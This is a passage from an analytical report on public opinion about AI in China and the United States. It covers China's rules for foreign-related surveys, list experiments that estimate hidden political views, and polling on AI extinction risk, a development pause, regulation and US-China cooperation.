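China has special rules for surveys that have a foreign client, foreign funding or a foreign partner, or whose results go abroad. Under the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Measures for the Administration of Foreign-related Investigation* (2004), only a licensed firm may carry them out. Unlike market research on goods and commercial services, a survey on social matters also needs official approval, and the applicant must submit the questionnaire and get permission for any later change. The rules ban surveys that could harm the national interest or undermine social stability. Officials said at the time that they wanted to protect state secrets and stability, according to *Statistics Bureau Explains Regulation of Surveys Involving Foreigners* (2004) by the CECC, a US government commission on China. The government may have amended the rules since.

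These rules may help explain why pollsters have much more data on Chinese attitudes to AI products than on fear of catastrophe. A question about the benefits of products that use AI looks like market research, but an official would probably have to read a question about whether AI could kill everyone before pollsters could ask it. Approved questionnaires must also show the license number and the name of the approving office on the front page, which reminds respondents that officials know about the survey.

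Small projects can apparently avoid trouble. Corvino, a US citizen who surveyed the Beijing students with a Chinese colleague, says the two ran the survey on their own and nobody seemed suspicious.

Some pollsters seem to leave out questions that invite criticism of the government. Edelman, for example, omitted its question about trust in government leaders from its Chinese survey. But pollsters do ask some political questions in China. Broomby reports that in the Chicago Council's 2025 survey, 48% of Chinese respondents wanted their country to share world leadership and 41% wanted it to dominate. This split suggests that respondents were not all repeating one official line.

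Researchers have also changed how they find respondents. According to Truex's *What We Know About Public Opinion in China* (2025), they used to run large face-to-face surveys, often with Chinese universities, and used GPS to reach people missing from official lists. Such projects have become harder over the past decade, so many researchers now use opt-in online panels. Some panel members take surveys almost professionally and rush through the questions, and bots are a growing problem. The panels often include too many Communist Party members, who may be more likely to give the official answer. Truex has never seen a survey that adequately represented Tibetans or Uyghurs.

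### How a list experiment works

A list experiment estimates how common a sensitive view is, such as distrust of a city's mayor, without any respondent revealing whether they hold it.

1. The researcher randomly divides 2,000 people into two groups of 1,000.
2. The first group reads four harmless statements, such as "I like spicy food" and "I would rather take a train than a plane". Each person reports only how many of them they agree with. The average is 2.1.
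3. The second group reads the same four statements plus "I distrust the mayor". The average is 2.5.
4. Because chance decided who went into which group, the four harmless statements should add about 2.1 to the second group's average as well. The other 0.4 must come from the fifth statement. Each person who agrees with it adds 1 and everyone else adds 0, so about 40% of people distrust the mayor.

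A woman who answers "3" has not revealed which three statements she agrees with. The protection fails if she agrees with all five, so researchers try to include items that few people would endorse together. *Making the List* (Nicholson and Huang 2022), a study of trust in government, asked people how many of these they trusted: neighbors, schoolmates or colleagues, drug users, and the police.

The method assumes that adding the sensitive statement does not change how people respond to the harmless ones, and that people report their totals honestly (*Hidden Topics*, 2026). The privacy it gives respondents also makes the estimate less precise. If the answers in each group have a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error on the 40% is about 9 points, compared with about 2 points if all 2,000 people were asked directly. A list experiment therefore needs roughly 16 times as many people to be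 as precise as a direct question.

### What people hide about politics

Nicholson and Huang surveyed 1,602 people online in 2018, soon after China removed the term limit on its presidency. They asked about trust in the central and local governments and support for the removal, both directly and in list experiments. They also summarize earlier work, including Tang's study of trust in the central government and online studies by Li, Shi and Zhu and by Robinson and Tannenberg. The list estimates for those two online studies come from Hickel's *Support for government in China*.

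Truex describes a similar experiment by Carter, Carter and Schick on support for Xi Jinping. The newest results are in *The shadow of social desirability bias* (Li, Lü and colleagues, 2026), which uses a 2015 survey of trust in county and district officials.

The last column of the table shows the gap between the two methods divided by the share who gave the safe answer when asked directly. For trust in the central government, for example, Nicholson and Huang found a gap of 13.7 points, and 90.4% gave the safe answer, so about 15% of those people were apparently hiding a different view.

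| Study | Sample | Safe answer | Asked directly | List experiment | Share of safe answers hiding another view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang | Nationally representative, in person | Trusts central government | 92% | 88% | 4% |
| Nicholson and Huang | 1,602 online | Trusts local government | 72.3% | 67.0% | 7% |
| Nicholson and Huang | 1,602 online | Trusts central government | 90.4% | 76.7% | 15% |
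| Robinson and Tannenberg | Online | Has confidence in national government | About 91% | 66% | 27% |
| Li, Shi and Zhu | Online | Trusts national leaders | About 90% | 62% | 31% |
| Carter, Carter and Schick | About 2,000 online in each of two rounds | Supports Xi Jinping | About 95% | 65–70% | 26–32% |
| Nicholson and Huang | Those of the 1,602 with a view | Supports removing the term limit | 59.6% | 37.0% | 38% |
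| Li and colleagues | 12,156 in person | Trusts local officials | 37.8% | 23.4% | 38% |

The last row is the least reliable, though it has the largest sample. Its direct answers come from a different survey a year earlier, in which people rated local officials from 0 to 10. Li and colleagues counted 6 or more as trust, and a stricter cutoff would have shrunk the gap.

Tang's low figure dates from 2012–13, before the online studies. Nicholson and Huang suggest that the subject has become more sensitive since then, but people may also answer differently online. Nicholson and Huang's results are easier to interpret because the same people answered all three questions. People hid their views more about the central government than about the local one, and most about the term limit, which affected Xi personally. In *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) reviewed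 30 years of list experiments and found that people overstated support for authoritarian governments by 14 points on average.

Other researchers doubt that fear explains much of this. *Who is afraid of the Chinese state* (Stockmann, Esarey and Zhang, 2018) used an indirect measure and found that Chinese participants' positive feelings about the state carried over into how they judged television. *In Government We Trust*, by Huang, Intawan and Nicholson, used a test of automatic associations and also found real trust in the government. But people's scores on that test were unrelated to the trust they reported, so their stated answers are a poor guide to who trusts the government.

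List experiments can also exaggerate how much people hide. *Is Putin's popularity (still) real*, by Gehlbach, Frye and colleagues, found that list experiments in Russia made Vladimir Putin look 10 to 20 points less popular than direct polls did. Its placebo experiments suggested that the method itself had lowered the estimates. Perhaps people lose count when a list gets longer. If the same thing happened in China, the percentages in the table's last column are too high.

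### Would people hide a fear of AI?

*Hidden Topics* is the closest study to a list experiment on AI risk, but it tests the hidden views of language models rather than people. Direct evidence is therefore lacking, and there are reasons both to expect self-censorship and to doubt it.

The Chinese government promotes AI as an engine of growth, and a news report quoted in New Savanna (2026) suggests that officials may therefore be silencing people who are pessimistic about it. Censors have removed posts about self-driving crashes, and state media have compared worries about taxi drivers' jobs to the Luddite movement.

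Respondents may give the official answer even when they aren't afraid. Truex quotes the economist Yasheng Huang, who warns that Chinese respondents sometimes treat a survey as an exam and try to guess the "standard" answer. According to Asterisk, every Chinese student learns that foreign powers defeated and humiliated the country after it missed the industrial revolution. A respondent who remembers that lesson could easily guess that the standard answer is that AI will do more good than harm.

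But the politically safe answer on catastrophe may be to express worry. MIRI reports that at the 2026 World AI Forum, Xi called for early warning and emergency response systems and for measures against loss of control. Respondents who want to please the government could now say that loss of control is a serious danger, so official warnings might inflate the fear reported in Chinese surveys. That was less likely in April 2024, when Corvino and Li surveyed the students, although China had signed the Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on AI risks, in 2023.

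How sensitive a fear is probably also depends on who would be blamed. Telling a pollster that AI might escape human control one day is fairly safe, but saying that the Chinese government couldn't stop it is less so. Surveillance was the students' top concern about AI, so they were willing to raise at least one awkward subject. Chinese participants in the small study by Brauner and colleagues also rated AI's supervision of private life as one of the riskier possibilities.

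Corvino noticed that the students who discussed the survey with the researchers didn't seem worried about answering and were mostly amused, because personal surveys are unusual in China. This is only an anecdote, and worried students would presumably have kept away.

Another clue is how often people refuse to answer. Truex and a colleague estimate that about 10% of Chinese citizens are uncomfortable revealing their attitudes to the regime in surveys. But among people born in the late 1980s and early 1990s, refusals on sensitive questions are about as common as in Western democracies. Li and colleagues, who compared four earlier studies, point out that well-educated people refuse less often but may be more likely to give false answers. The students' willingness to answer is therefore weak evidence that they were honest.

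### How much hiding would close the gap?

In the student survey, 17.3% agreed that AI could threaten the human race, compared with 44% of Americans who had called extinction by AI likely a year earlier. If a share *p* admit to a view and the true share is *T*, the proportion of everyone else who must be hiding it is

(*T* − *p*) / (1 − *p*)

For the students to match the Americans, about 32% of those who did not agree, (0.44 − 0.173) / (1 − 0.173), would have to have believed in the danger and hidden it. That is about 275 of roughly 850 students.

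This is the same measure as the last column of the table. To match the Americans' figure, students would have to hide a fear of extinction by AI about as often as the highest estimate of how often adults hide doubts about Xi Jinping. If they hid it at the 15% rate that Nicholson and Huang found for the central government, their true figure would be about 30%, still 14 points below the Americans'.

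People who hide their views may find it easier to give a neutral answer than to disagree. Nicholson and Huang's list experiment suggested that about 56% of people who were neutral about the term limit when asked directly opposed its removal. If the same proportion of neutral students secretly believed in the danger, the total share who believed in it would rise to about 28%. For that share to reach 44%, a quarter of the students who disagreed would also have to have been hiding their views.

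The result also depends on the American figure. Matching the 36% of Americans who were concerned in late 2024 would require a hiding rate of about 23%, which is within the range of the online studies. A rough adjustment for the Beijing students' elite status, based on Harvard students' answers, could close the gap even if no students hid their views.

Political list experiments are only a rough guide here, because people who criticize a leader may fear punishment, while people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe usually don't. Most of the experiments also used online panels, whereas the students answered on a campus platform and gave their WeChat IDs to get paid.

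Self-censorship is much less likely to explain the gap in general optimism. If Chinese respondents to the Ipsos survey hid negative views of AI at the highest rate in the table, 38%, about 53% would still believe that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks. Fewer than 45% of Americans say so. The rate of self-censorship would have to be at least 47% to erase the gap.

### Pressures on American answers

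Americans have less reason to fear their government when they answer a survey, but they also adjust their answers. On unfamiliar subjects, people often take cues from politicians they like. Liberals' concern about AI ending humanity rose by 19 points between 2023 and September 2026, while conservatives' hardly changed. The rise may be partly real fear and partly a way of opposing a Republican administration that promotes AI.

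Partisan pressure can distort answers without changing the national total. Suppose that half of liberals and half of conservatives fear extinction, and that the two groups are the same size. If 10% of liberals claim a fear they don't have and 10% of conservatives hide one they do, a poll would show the fear among 60% of liberals and 40% of conservatives. The total would still be 50%, so a list experiment on the whole country would not detect the distortion. The same could happen in China if party members and other citizens felt pressure in opposite directions.

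Many American polls on AI also have sponsors with a cause. The AI Policy Institute, which commissioned the 2023 poll of American voters on extinction risk, campaigns for stricter controls on AI. A sponsor can influence results by choosing the wording or publishing only the answers that help its cause. *Surveys Considered Harmful* (2024) also lists experimenter effects among the biases in AI surveys. But groups with a cause don't always get alarming numbers. Rethink Priorities has close ties to the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risk very seriously, yet its 2023 poll produced some of the lowest American figures on extinction.

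A list experiment on extinction in both countries would be a better test than any of these comparisons. Assuming random samples and a standard deviation of 1, about 450 people in each country would give an 80% chance of detecting hidden fear if 27% of people had it, which is enough to close the student gap. If only 5% did, the experiment would need about 12,500 people in each country. It should also include a placebo statement that is true of a known share of people, because undercounting on long lists would make hidden fear look rarer than it is.

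## Support for regulation, a pause and cooperation

Fear of AI matters to an agreement between the United States and China mainly because it affects what people would accept to be safer. Large majorities in both countries want AI regulated, and when two researchers asked both publics the same question about regulation in December 2025, the average answers were nearly the same. A pause in AI development has had more support in American polls than in the few Chinese ones. Most Americans would like AI to develop more slowly, but many of them also worry about falling behind China.

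### A six-month pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Researchers in the United States and China then asked people whether they agreed with it, which is the closest the two countries have come to sharing a survey question about a halt.

In April 2024, 35.2% of the Beijing students Corvino and Li surveyed supported a worldwide pause of at least six months and 43.3% opposed it. American support had been higher a year earlier. YouGov found 58% to 61% in favor, depending on the wording, and Rethink Priorities found 51%. *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*, the version of the student survey published by the Jamestown Foundation, notes this difference.

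The other Chinese figure comes from the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence's *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023), which collected 566 anonymous answers online by April 4, 2023, six days after the letter appeared. The pause that the letter proposed had the support of 27.4% of respondents. Another 5.7% wanted to pause research on all large models, so quoting only the 27% leaves out some of the strongest supporters. Another 30.6% opposed a pause, and 29.5% thought it would not work.

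| Survey | Year | Respondents | For a pause | Against | For, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 2023 | US adults | 58–61% | 19–23% | 72–76% |
| Rethink Priorities | 2023 | US adults | 51% | 25% | 67% |
| Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence | 2023 | 566 people in China, many in technical fields | 33% | 31% | 52% |
| Corvino and Li | 2024 | 1,028 students in Beijing | 35% | 43% | 45% |

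The answer "it would not work" probably lowered support in the center's survey. Even people who were very afraid of losing control of AI could choose it because they expected some laboratory to cheat. Question wording may have raised support in American surveys. YouGov wrote that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter, while Rethink Priorities wrote "some" and found less support.

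The students' elite status could explain the rest of the gap. If elite American students' support for a pause were lower by the same proportion as Harvard students' agreement about extinction risk, 29% to 35% of them would have backed one, no more than in Beijing. This is only a guess, because nobody seems to have asked American students about a pause.

The center's sample was also far from typical. About 92% of respondents had heard of "giant AI models" before the survey, when many people in China presumably had not. MIRI reports that the survey's lead author, Zeng Yi, had signed the open letter, so the lukewarm result at least did not favor his own view.

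### Slowing down, stopping and banning

By September 2026, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was too slow, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a poll of 2,140 people from a probability-based panel. When the Quinnipiac University Poll that month gave respondents four options for what American companies should do, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated. CBS News likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

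These results don't mean that Americans had become less willing to halt AI development since 2023, when more than half backed a six-month pause. The pause question had no milder option, and some people who said yes would probably have chosen "slow down" if they could.

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) shows that support for a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's depends heavily on the alternative offered. In June the institute asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies, including a ban that would last until research proves such systems safe. In this poll, 63% chose the ban over no regulation, but 21% chose it over mandatory safety standards.

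In the same poll, 82% of voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. The question offered no competing option, and the sponsor advocates a position on the issue, so the figure is probably near the upper limit of real support. To guard against people's tendency to agree with statements, the American questionnaire in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) included one item supporting regulation that slows AI down and one opposing it.

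There seems to be no Chinese poll on slowing AI down, or on banning superintelligence, to set beside these.

### The same questions in both countries

The best recent comparison is by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed at least 2,000 adults in each of seven countries, using opt-in panels with quotas for age, gender and education. Respondents rated their agreement that AI requires regulation on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average was 5.59 in China and 5.40 in the United States.

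If the samples were random, the 90% interval for the difference would run from about 0.12 to 0.26 points, so the two averages would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 0.3 points. That margin is small on a scale with six steps. Few results on AI in the two countries come as close to showing equality. But this result is about support for regulation, and people can want AI regulated because of fake videos or stolen data without fearing a catastrophe.

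Chinese respondents also rated every specific proposal in the survey higher than anyone else did, which Lundgren and Tallberg attribute to how people use rating scales. The same habit may have raised the 5.59. To get around it, they also showed each respondent nine pairs of invented proposals and made them choose one from each pair. The proposals varied in whether their purpose was safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or international.

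People in all seven countries leaned toward safety over innovation, and Americans were among those who did so most strongly. The preference in China was not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.07), but it was significant without the survey weights, so Chinese respondents probably care somewhat more about safety than innovation, though less than Americans do.

The answers on international rules are less encouraging for an agreement. Chinese respondents preferred national to international regulation, Americans had no clear preference, and people in the other five countries preferred international regulation. Across the seven countries, support for international rules was greater for AI in war than in workplaces or policing, so an agreement limited to weapons might win more support. The proposals did not mention a treaty between the United States and China, or a pause.

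About 31% of the Chinese respondents and 44% of the Americans failed a fairly demanding attention check. The results were much the same when limited to those who passed.

### Why optimists want rules

Of the Beijing students, 85.3% wanted the government to regulate AI and 6.0% did not. About 80% expected AI to do more good than harm, so at least 65% held both views. In the center's 2023 survey, 91% wanted a mandatory ethics, safety and governance framework for every large model used in social services, and 86% thought such models were good for society.

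In the United States, people who want AI regulated are often those who worry about it. Lundgren and Tallberg also found, across seven countries, that people who saw AI as risky were more supportive of regulation. But China ranked highest in support for regulation, when it should have ranked near the bottom if worry were the only reason to want rules.

One explanation is that rules are part of what makes people optimistic, so optimistic people also support regulation. Xinhua lists stronger legal safeguards among its reasons for Chinese optimism, and Gillespie and colleagues found that believing existing laws are adequate was one of the strongest influences on trust in AI. However, Lundgren and Tallberg found no link between trust in government and support for regulating AI once they had allowed for differences between countries.

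Another explanation is that Chinese respondents may not associate regulation with slowing development. In the two researchers' survey, they clearly preferred government rules to company rules, more strongly than respondents in any other country, but only weakly preferred safety to innovation. Many of them may see a regulated industry as one that the state guides. The center's respondents seem to have thought similarly. Among those who opposed the pause, 83% still supported the mandatory framework, and one common comment was that China should respond to the challenges of large models without stopping development. Among people who work on large models, 46% opposed a pause and 81% supported the framework.

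Equal support for regulation in the two countries could hide disagreement about its purpose. Among the students surveyed, 85% wanted regulation but only 35% wanted even a six-month pause, so an American negotiator would be wrong to read the first figure as support for a halt.

### Would people in China agree to regulate anything?

The students' 85% may also be weak evidence of attitudes to AI. If most people in China think the government should regulate delivery drivers, video games and karaoke bars, the figure would reflect a general view of government. A reader of the survey asked Corvino how often Chinese people say in polls that the government should regulate something. Corvino didn't know, had seen no Chinese survey with that question, and suspected it might be taboo.

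More of the students opposed the pause than supported it, so they did not endorse every restriction put to them. This does not show that they answered independently of the government, because a pause goes against its plans for AI and regulation does not. A student who always sides with the government would have answered as the majority did.

Support for regulating AI is also high in the United States. In November 2022, a Harris poll for MITRE, an American research organization, found 82% of adults in favor. Two months later, a Monmouth University poll found 55% in favor of a federal agency that would oversee AI as the Food and Drug Administration oversees medicines. In September 2026, Quinnipiac found 86% in favor of making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". That is close to the students' 85%, but the students' question didn't mention a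 drawback.

A pollster could cheaply test whether support for AI regulation reflects fear of AI by asking randomly assigned groups about different technologies. If 85% of one group wanted the government to regulate AI and 84% of another wanted it to regulate electric bicycles, the AI figure would show almost nothing about fear. If only 50% wanted rules for bicycles, the 35-point gap would need explaining.

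### Fear of the rival

People who fear AI may still oppose a pause if they fear losing to the other country more. Suppose 60% of people in both Northland and Southland fear losing control of AI, but half of the fearful people in Northland oppose a pause because they think Southland would cheat. If the other fearful people in both countries support a pause and no one else does, it has 60% support in Southland and 30% in Northland, although fear of AI is equally common in both.

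Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), published in July, found that 43% of Americans in June 2026 thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, while 22% thought it not too important or not at all important. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think it extremely or very important (54% to 34%). Only 12% of Americans thought their country was ahead, while 36% thought China was and 33% weren't sure. President Trump thinks the United States is ahead. *More Americans think China is world leader in AI, new survey reveals* (Seth, 2026) reports that on the day Pew published its findings, he said of the AI race that "whoever wins that race is probably going to win".

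In the September AP-NORC poll, which asked about each goal separately, about 8 in 10 Americans said that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). People can want both, so polls that force a choice between them are more useful.

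Polls disagree on whether Americans would slow AI development at the risk of falling behind China. In a Fox News poll of registered voters, 8 in 10 favored a careful approach and 2 in 10 preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters in April 2026 and found that a majority supported stricter rules even if they might give China the lead (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). In the Politico poll of September 2026, Americans were split on whether it would be acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind, although 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Trump voters were particularly likely to prioritize the lead (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). The Fox poll may have found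 the most support for caution because its question made caution sound as if it had no downside.

In a poll published no later than July 2024 by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, 66% of respondents at first preferred policies that limit rapid AI development and 19% preferred policies that allow it. After questions about China becoming the leader in AI, the figures were 50% and 33%. The same poll found that 74% did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an international agreement to limit AI. Naming the party instead of the country probably reduced trust, but distrust would still be widespread even if the wording inflated the figure considerably.

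Distrust doesn't rule out support for a deal that binds both sides. In a poll that the AI Policy Institute ran no later than August 2024, 59% of American voters supported an agreement with China to ban AI in drone warfare, and 20% opposed it. In another of its polls, 71% opposed letting the chip company Nvidia sell high-performance chips to China. In the institute's June 2026 poll, 55% supported international coordination on AI standards, but the question was about coordination with allies. In a June 2025 survey for the Committee of 100, a civic group, most Americans wanted greater cooperation with China on diplomatic issues, according to The Star's *US-China cooperation backed by most Americans, new national survey reveals* (2026).

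Little comparable Chinese polling exists. Broomby reports that in the Chicago Council's 2025 survey, 17% of Chinese respondents saw the United States as a friend, the lowest share for any country listed, but 61% wanted China to cooperate with Washington in some cases and limit US power in others. There seems to be no published Chinese poll on how important it is to lead in AI, or on whether the United States would keep an AI agreement.

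When asked directly about cooperation, 60.7% of the students doubted that AI would develop safely unless China and the United States worked together, while 25.7% thought it would be safe regardless. The majority's answer is also the politically safe one. *China-US collaboration in AI not an option but an imperative* (2026), an editorial in the state-run newspaper Global Times, argues that no country can deal with the risks of AI alone. Students who believed this would have given the same answer as students who had only heard it often. The result also fits poorly with the Chinese preference for national rules in the seven-country survey. Perhaps elite students are more internationalist than other adults, or perhaps people want the two governments to talk while each writes its own laws.

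### From opinion to policy in the United States

Most Americans (64%) think AI is developing too fast, but Trump has resisted slowing it down because of China. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67% disapprove of how he is handling AI.

Voters who want slower development have no obvious party to choose. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Trump, more people answered "about the same" on AI regulation (24%) than on any other issue. Few people rank AI among their top concerns.

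Political scientists disagree about how much ordinary people's opinions affect policy. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 policy questions and found that average citizens had little or no influence once the preferences of rich people and business groups were taken into account. Critics have replied that rich and middle-income Americans usually want the same things, so average citizens often get their way anyway. Technology companies are a well-funded interest group on AI, though some of their leaders have called for a slowdown.

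### From opinion to policy in China

Research on how the Chinese government responds to public opinion mostly concerns local matters. For *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (2016), Jidong Chen, Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu posted requests for help with welfare payments to 2,103 county governments, and about a third responded. Officials were considerably more likely to respond if the writer threatened collective action or a complaint to higher authorities, but claiming to be a loyal party member made no difference.

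Chinese officials therefore respond to citizens, seemingly to avoid trouble. People who mention their fear of extinction only to a pollster create no such risk. People who lose their jobs to AI might protest, so Beijing has more reason to watch opinion on employment than on loss of control. However, the experiment was about welfare claims in individual counties, and public pressure may have much less effect on national strategy for a technology that leaders consider vital.

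Scientists' influence on Chinese leaders is better documented than the public's. Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces the origins of China's AI safety association, CnAISDA, to the concerns of a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. Senior Chinese figures later attended the 2023 safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain and signed an international statement on extinction risk. Their involvement made safety a legitimate policy priority, though a lower one than economic growth. Zeng, who ran the pause survey, has also warned the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. If fear reaches policy in China this way, a survey of a few hundred leading scientists would be a better guide to Beijing's next move than a national survey.

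Public opinion could still matter after an agreement, because people who thought the danger was imaginary would be slower to accept losing useful products.

### What specialists expect

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asked 350 foreign policy experts what they expected AI governance to look like in 2035. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that more than 80% expected it to be fragmented. The experts considered a bilateral agreement between the United States and China the most likely way to get binding rules.

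An expert can rank a US-China deal as the most likely route and still think it unlikely, for example by giving it a 15% chance and every alternative less than 10%. Brandt and Segal themselves call such a deal "a dim prospect". But the two governments do talk about AI, and Tsinghua CISS reports that unofficial meetings on AI risks between Chinese and American experts have continued despite the tension.

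More than 70% of the experts thought that a serious accident was the most likely trigger for change. Lundgren and Tallberg point out that opinion on nuclear power has shifted sharply after accidents, and opinion on AI might do the same. But Chinese censors could suppress news of an accident, and an American company might keep a near miss to itself, so the same accident could alarm one public but not the other.
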